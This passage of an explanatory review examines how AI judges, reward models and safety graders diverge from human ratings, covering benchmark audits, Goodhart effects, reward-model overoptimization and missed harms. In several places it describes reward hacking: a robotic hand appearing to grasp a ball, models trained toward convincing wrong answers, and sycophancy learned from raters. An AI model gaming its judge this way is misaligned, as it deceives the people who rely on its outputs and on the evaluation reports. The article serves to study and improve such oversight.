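*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used both designs. Physicists traced 308 apparent errors on six benchmarks to their source, and only 19 were the AI's own mistakes. The question or its reference solution was faulty in 194 cases, and the grading was faulty in 95. One grading program gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the reference solution was written as √6P/18, which is the same quantity.

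On four of the benchmarks, the physicists examined only questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt in an earlier run, and removed the faulty ones. They removed 86 of the 202 questions in the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, and the model's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. Deleting 86 questions with a score of zero would by itself raise 47.3% to about 82%, so the deletions can account for the whole rise. The new score is fair only if few of the questions the model passed were faulty, and the physicists didn't check those questions.

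The audit of CMT-Benchmark, which tests condensed matter theory, is more convincing because the physicists checked all 50 questions regardless of the model's answers. They found 30 faulty, repaired 29 and dropped one. GPT-5.6-Sol's score then rose from 61.0% to 87.2%. Other datasets have far fewer faults. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026), experts found that about 3% of the science questions they sampled were faulty.

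The number of errors found also depends on the referee. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) flagged 450 suspicious labels among 8,552 human preferences between chatbot answers. One referee confirmed 191 as errors, at least two of three referees confirmed 118, and all three confirmed 38. The referees seem to have been AI models, which could mistake a preference they share for a human error. The FDA advises using the best available standard as the referee, but it is hard to say what that would be for a preference.

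### When people can't check the AI's verdict

Disagreements are harder to settle when no available expert can recognise the right answer. Chandra and colleagues doubt that any physicist could attempt more than a fraction of their 50 problems. They could grade the AI only because a specialist had already solved each problem.

Checking an answer is sometimes much easier than finding it. One question in the audit by Ansari and colleagues required the sum of three quantities called symmetry factors. GPT-5.6-Sol correctly found the factors, 48, 16 and 128, on all four attempts, but then added their reciprocals. A reader who couldn't have derived the factors could still see that the model had added the wrong numbers.

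A formal proof makes checking easier still, because a program can verify every step, however hard the proof was to find. People still have to make sure that the formal statement means the same as the original question, since a valid proof based on a faulty formula would prove the wrong claim. They often get this wrong. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (Brunello, Curaba and colleagues, 2026) examined English sentences and their translations into formal logic. Two reviewers with training in logic found errors in 42.5% of 275 entries from FOLIO and 42% of 100 from MALLS. GPT-4 had written the MALLS formulas, and the dataset's creators had described these 100 as checked by people.

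In assisted review, an AI points out possible faults and a person decides whether they are real. Brunello and colleagues had an AI mark doubtful formulas in FOLIO and suggest replacements. To reach 90% accuracy, people would have to review about 20% of the entries with this help, and 76% without it. But people can't repair 40% of the labels by reviewing 20% of the entries, so some of the improvement must come from AI replacements that nobody reviewed.

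The researchers also tried the method on 213 formulas already known to be correct, and it introduced almost no errors. The results on FOLIO and MALLS show how many wrong labels the method repairs, but only because the reviewers could judge every formula themselves. The results therefore don't show how well assisted review works on items too hard for the reviewers.

To test that, researchers need hard items whose answers they know by construction. They can multiply two large prime numbers and ask for the factors, or plant an error in a sound proof. The only problem in *TheoPhysEval* that no AI solved was of this kind. It asked for an equation that would produce a given curve, and its creator already knew the equation.

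Suppose reviewers see 100 right and 100 wrong AI verdicts on such items. Without help, they accept 95 of the right ones and 60 of the wrong ones. With an AI assistant, they still accept 95 of the right ones, but only 30 of the wrong ones. The assistant halves the number of wrong verdicts they accept, but they still accept 30% of them. Researchers should also test an assistant that argues for the wrong verdict, because people's judgments tend to move towards an AI's suggestions.

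Items with known answers can also be used to test the AI judge directly. If it makes no mistakes on 100 randomly chosen items, its error rate on items of the same kind is probably below 3%. The result is much weaker evidence about other kinds of item. Planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones, and a problem that nobody has solved may differ from every problem in the test.

Contradictions can reveal errors even when nobody knows the answer. If an AI judge calls a mathematical claim true and later calls its negation true, at least one verdict is wrong, and a person can see this without understanding the mathematics.

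## What happens to the gap when AI judgments are used in training and safety tests?

Developers often act on an AI judge's scores. They may show users the highest-scoring of several answers, train a model to write more answers like it, or release a model because the judge found few harmful outputs. Whether these decisions are good depends on how people would rate the outputs that the judge scored highly or passed. The gap between AI and human judgments on those outputs can be very different from the gap on ordinary outputs.

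Suppose AI and human scores each follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They are jointly normal (related by a straight line with even scatter), with a correlation of 0.6. The average gap over all outputs is zero. A chatbot writes 100 answers, and the developer keeps the one with the highest AI score. On average, that answer has an AI score of 2.5 but a human score of only 0.6 × 2.5 = 1.5.

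The judge overrates the chosen answer by one standard deviation, although it doesn't overrate answers in general. The cause is regression to the mean, which may also have affected the essay marks, but here the errors are in the AI's scores.

The correlation also falls, to 0.23 among the top 1% of answers by AI score, because their AI scores are so similar. These answers are still good, with an average human score of 1.6.

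### When more selection makes outputs worse

With jointly normal scores, choosing from more answers always raises the expected human score, though by less than the AI score suggests. A rare flaw in the judge can reverse this. Suppose one answer in 1,000 contains a phrase that makes the judge give it a score of 6, while people find such answers average. The overall correlation barely changes, from 0.60 to 0.59, but the effect on the chosen answer is large:

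| Answers to choose from | AI score of the winner, no flaw | Human score, no flaw | Human score, with the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 1.9 | 0.7 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 2.3 | 0.0 |

With 10,000 answers, about ten contain the phrase, and one of them almost always wins. A researcher who compared AI and human scores on 200 random answers would have an 82% chance of seeing no answer containing the phrase.

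This is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat the AI score as true quality plus an unrelated error, and prove that the outcome depends on how common extreme errors are. Selecting for higher AI scores keeps raising the expected quality if extreme errors are rare enough. But if they are much more common than extreme quality, outputs with very high AI scores are on average no better than ordinary ones. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes the reverse case, in which extreme quality is more common than extreme error and selection stays useful.

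Kwa and colleagues tested two open judges and found little sign of common extreme errors. However, they expect errors in practice to be related to quality, and their reassuring result doesn't account for this.

A low correlation between AI and human scores among the selected outputs doesn't prove harm. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) calls a case "benign" if that correlation disappears while the true goal still rises to its maximum, as happens when the scores are jointly normal. Researchers should therefore look first at the average human score of the selected outputs.

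### Reward models

A reward model is an AI judge that developers train to predict human preferences and then use to train other models. The usual kind, as Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) explain in *RewardBench 2*, learns from pairs of answers and gives each answer one score:

chance that answer 1 is preferred = e^(score 1) ÷ (e^(score 1) + e^(score 2))

If two answers score 2 and 1, the chance that a rater prefers the first is 73%. Developers can use these scores to pick the best of several answers or as the reward in reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning can move a model further from its starting point than picking does, towards answers that it would almost never have written before and that no human rater has seen.

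Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human ratings were too expensive, a large reward model took the place of people. The researchers trained smaller reward models on its preferences, then optimised answers for the smaller models' scores. The large model's score first rose and then fell. When they picked the best of n answers, it followed this formula:

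large model's score = d × (α − β × d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence between the selected answers and the original ones, and is about 1.9 for the best of 100 answers and about 3.2 for the best of 60,000. α is the initial rate of improvement, and β measures how quickly further selection undoes the improvement. The score peaks at d = α/(2β).

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the reward model learned from. If longer answers were always better in its training data, for example, the model may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. Independent, normally distributed errors can't explain the fall, since they would let the score keep rising. Larger reward models and more training data reduced the problem. The experiments used GPT-3 models and no human verdicts, so the exact curves may not apply to current systems or to people.

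### Does a more accurate reward model train a better model?

A reward model's accuracy predicts its results well when it only picks from existing answers. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models choose the best of 16 answers to questions in areas such as mathematics and coding. The models' accuracy on *RewardBench 2* correlated at 0.87 with the quality of their choices.

They also used 17 reward models in reinforcement learning, where accuracy predicted the results much less well. Once a reward model was reasonably good, higher accuracy made little difference. Some of the most accurate reward models gave poor results because they were built on a different base model from the one being trained, or had been trained on different kinds of prompt.

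Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, trained four small language models with 13 reward models each. The correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the improvement after training stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Another reward model measured the improvement, but a GPT judge gave similar results.

Their explanation is that accuracy counts every wrong ranking equally, but some errors affect training more than others. An error matters little if the model in training almost never writes the misjudged answer, or if the answer's score is below the model's current average. Some errors help. Suppose the best answer should score 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1. If the model writes the mediocre answer much more often than the best one, correct scores can keep it favouring the mediocre answer for a long time. Wrongly scoring that answer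 −1 pushes the model towards the best one. Shang and colleagues adjusted accuracy to ignore errors that are probably harmless, which usually improved the prediction, but it remained weak.

An AI judge can also choose the right answer for the wrong reasons. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied reward models that write out their reasoning before choosing an answer. They trained Qwen3-8B with two that had almost the same accuracy, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B. The reward rose in both cases, but Qwen3-8B's performance on other tests improved with Qwen3-14B as its judge and collapsed with RRM-32B.

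Lai and colleagues then measured how many of each reward model's *correct* verdicts rested on poor reasons, such as preferring a comforting reply because it used bullet points:

| Reward model | Accuracy, HelpSteer3 | Poor reasons | Accuracy, RewardBench 2 | Poor reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRM-32B | 74.7% | 59.0% | 88.5% | 36.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.1% | 40.0% | 87.9% | 20.1% |
| Qwen3-14B, further trained on verdicts | 75.5% | 46.9% | 88.1% | 29.0% |
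| Qwen3-14B, further trained on verdicts and reasons | 76.3% | 29.2% | 92.0% | 14.6% |

RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B differ in many ways, so the first two rows alone can't show that poor reasons caused the collapse. The last two rows are better evidence because both reward models started from Qwen3-14B, and language models improved more when trained with the one that had also learned from reasons. Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote most of the reference reasons and judged whether other reasons matched them, so "poor" partly means "unlike Gemini's". Wang, Liu and colleagues also argue in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* that correct verdicts with incorrect reasons make reward models less dependable in training.

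### Safety graders

In safety tests, an AI judge often decides whether a model's answers are harmful. Its verdicts can depend heavily on the criterion and the subject. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, gave six AI judges the same answers from GPT-4o mini. One set of 300 requests concerned automated decisions and advice in regulated fields such as finance. Another set of 56 concerned subjects such as violence, self-harm and crime. The table shows how far the judges agreed with one another in English:

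| Criterion | Advice: raw agreement | Advice: alpha | Violence and crime: raw agreement | Violence and crime: alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 74% | −0.04 | 92% | 0.60 |
| Refuses the request | 99.8% | 0.40 | 95% | 0.90 |
| Helpful | 90% | 0.19 | 90% | 0.78 |
| Gives warnings | 82% | 0.13 | 81% | 0.52 |
| Explains its decision | 77% | 0.54 | 77% | 0.52 |
| Culturally sensitive | 85% | 0.19 | 54% | 0.03 |

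Raw agreement on helpfulness is the same for both sets, but on advice most of it comes from judges giving the same common verdict. In an extreme case, GPT-4o mini gave every advice answer in all six languages the same safety verdict, so its verdicts couldn't separate safe answers from unsafe ones.

Some of the disagreement reflects different standards rather than noise. Claude Haiku 4.5 labeled most of the advice answers unsafe on the grounds that an AI shouldn't give such advice. The study has no human labels, so it can't show which judge was closest to human judgments. It does show that the choice of judge could decide whether a model passes a test on financial advice.

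*Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations* (Reese, Haimes and colleagues, 2026) compares AI verdicts with human ones. The researchers turned published case descriptions of psychosis into 16 user messages and collected four models' replies to each. Clinicians helped write seven yes-or-no criteria, such as whether a reply validates a delusion. Two people without clinical training applied the criteria and settled their disagreements together, so the human verdicts come from informed lay raters rather than clinicians.

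Gemini 2.5 Pro had a kappa of 0.75 with the settled labels, and the two raters had a kappa of 0.80 with each other. Gemini is probably further behind the raters than these figures suggest, because the raters' figure doesn't measure agreement with the settled labels. A rater whose view prevailed in half of the disagreements would have a kappa of about 0.90 with those labels, although this comparison favours the rater, who helped to settle them.

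The overall kappa also obscures low agreement on one criterion. The majority vote of three AI judges had a kappa of 0.74 overall and 0.97 on whether a reply failed to suggest professional help, but only 0.34 on whether it embellished or encouraged a delusion. One reply that the researchers highlight advised a user who believed that hostile forces were attacking to build a "physical or metaphysical" barrier. A developer worried about such replies needs the delusion criterion, which had the lowest agreement. Every message in the study showed psychosis, so the results don't measure false alarms on ordinary conversations.

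### One rule or fifty-seven

An AI judge's verdict on a rule can change when it checks other rules at the same time. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) gave six judges 500 conversations and 57 rules simplified from OpenAI's published rules for its models. The judges checked each rule in a separate request, then all 57 in one request. For 65% to 79% of the rules, depending on the judge, the violation rate differed significantly between the two settings. Nearly all of these rates were lower when the judges checked the rules together.

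A chatbot told a parent that melatonin was generally safe for a 10-year-old and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found that the reply broke the rule against regulated advice when it saw only that rule, but found no violation when it saw all 57 rules. On their project page, Liao and colleagues also describe a reply agreeing that a user's family would be better off if the user died. Olmo-3-32B found that the reply broke the rule against encouraging self-harm only when the model checked that rule alone.

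The researchers call a judge inconsistent on a conversation if its verdict on the whole set of rules differs from the verdict implied by its separate checks of each rule. Inconsistency rose from roughly 10–30% of conversations with two rules to 40–80% with all 57. Some of this growth could come from false alarms. If a judge wrongly reports a violation in 1% of separate checks, 57 checks will produce at least one false alarm for 44% of harmless conversations. But accumulated false alarms can't explain the leniency on individual rules, because that comparison covers one rule at a time.

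When the judges had to give a verdict on each of the 57 rules before the overall one, the overall verdict almost always followed from the individual ones, so what changed must be how they applied each rule, not how they combined the verdicts. This prompt reduced inconsistency for three judges and increased it for two. Training Gemma-4-31B to match its own separate checks was more effective, cutting its inconsistency from 70.9% to 37.5%. Rewriting the rules to state exceptions and priorities also helped.

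Without human ratings, the study can't show which setting is closer to people's judgments. A stricter verdict may be wrong, and other rules sometimes justify leniency. But a developer who compares a judge with people one rule at a time, then uses it with all the rules together, has tested it under the wrong conditions.

### Missed harms and false alarms

When harmful outputs are rare, an AI judge's overall agreement with people mostly measures how rarely it flags anything. Suppose people would call 100 of a model's 10,000 outputs harmful. An AI judge that catches 80 of them and wrongly flags 198 harmless outputs agrees with people on 97.8% of outputs, while a judge that flagged nothing would agree on 99%.

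Researchers should therefore report the share of harmful outputs that the judge misses (20% here) separately from the share of harmless outputs that it flags (2%). The two errors also have different consequences. A missed harmful output may reach a user, while a false alarm blocks a good answer or, in training, trains the model to refuse reasonable requests.

False alarms are easy to count, because people only have to check the 278 flagged outputs. The 20 missed harms are scattered among the 9,722 outputs that the judge passed, so a random sample of 500 would contain about one. Even if the sample contained none, the judge could still have missed about 58 harms and caught only 58% of the total. Researchers can search more efficiently by having people check the passed outputs that a second judge flags, as well as a random sample of the rest. Planting harmful outputs also helps.

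### Why a smaller gap may not be an improvement

Now the developer uses the same judge to train the model. The model learns to avoid most of what the judge flags, but has no reason to avoid the harms that it misses:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful outputs | 100 | 28 |
| Harms the judge catches | 80 | 8 |
| Harms the judge misses | 20 | 20 |
| False alarms | 198 | 20 |
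| Agreement with people | 97.8% | 99.6% |
| Share of harms caught | 80% | 29% |

The model has become safer, and the gap between the judge and people has shrunk, but the same unchanged judge now misses most of the remaining harms. If the developer reported only how many outputs the judge flagged, harmful outputs would seem to have fallen by 90%, from 278 to 28, when they actually fell by 72%.

Training on human approval can also hide mistakes that people make. Suppose that before training, 60% of a model's answers are correct, 10% are wrong but convincing, and 30% are obviously wrong. People approve the correct and the convincing answers, which make up 70% of the total. After training, 65% are correct, 30% are wrong but convincing, and 5% are obviously wrong. Approval has risen to 95%, but the share of approved answers that are wrong has risen from 14% to 32%. A reward model that predicted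 approval perfectly would show no gap before or after training.

Gao and colleagues mention a real case in which a robotic hand learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball without doing so. Models' tendency to side with the user could arise the same way if raters prefer answers that agree with them. Comparing the AI with the same raters can't reveal such errors, so some outputs need adjudication.

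*R-Align* reports a related problem in the judge itself. Further training on verdicts alone made Qwen3-14B slightly more accurate, but more of its correct verdicts had poor reasons. The same training had little effect on the reasons given by a smaller model, Qwen3-8B.

### Checking again after training

Training changes a model's outputs, so a developer can't rely on ratings collected beforehand. Each new version needs ratings from people who haven't seen the AI judge's scores. The developer can use human ratings of a random sample of recent outputs to estimate the average gap and correct the AI judge's average score. The developer also needs human ratings of a separate sample of the outputs the AI judge scores highest, since training pushes the model towards those.

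In the earlier example of a phrase that earns a score of 6, a random sample of 100 answers has about a 10% chance of including one with the phrase. A sample of 100 from the top 1% by AI score would include about ten with the phrase, and raters who read them would probably notice it.

Because of regression to the mean, the outputs an AI judge scores highest will usually look overrated even if the judge has no special flaw. Developers should therefore group outputs by AI score and compare the average human score in each group. Selection still helps if human scores rise more slowly than the AI's, but if they fall in the highest groups, more training on the same scores will probably make the outputs worse.

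The new ratings can also train a better reward model. Gao and colleagues calculated the effect of splitting the same amount of reinforcement learning into k rounds, with a new reward model for each. Under simplifying assumptions they didn't test, this would add β × d × log(k) to the final score, where β is now the value for reinforcement learning. Going from one round to two would help as much as going from two to four. Retraining wouldn't remove the overrating that comes from random error. The developer should also keep some of the ratings out of training to test the new reward model, because it can fit the examples it learned from and still misjudge the next version's outputs.
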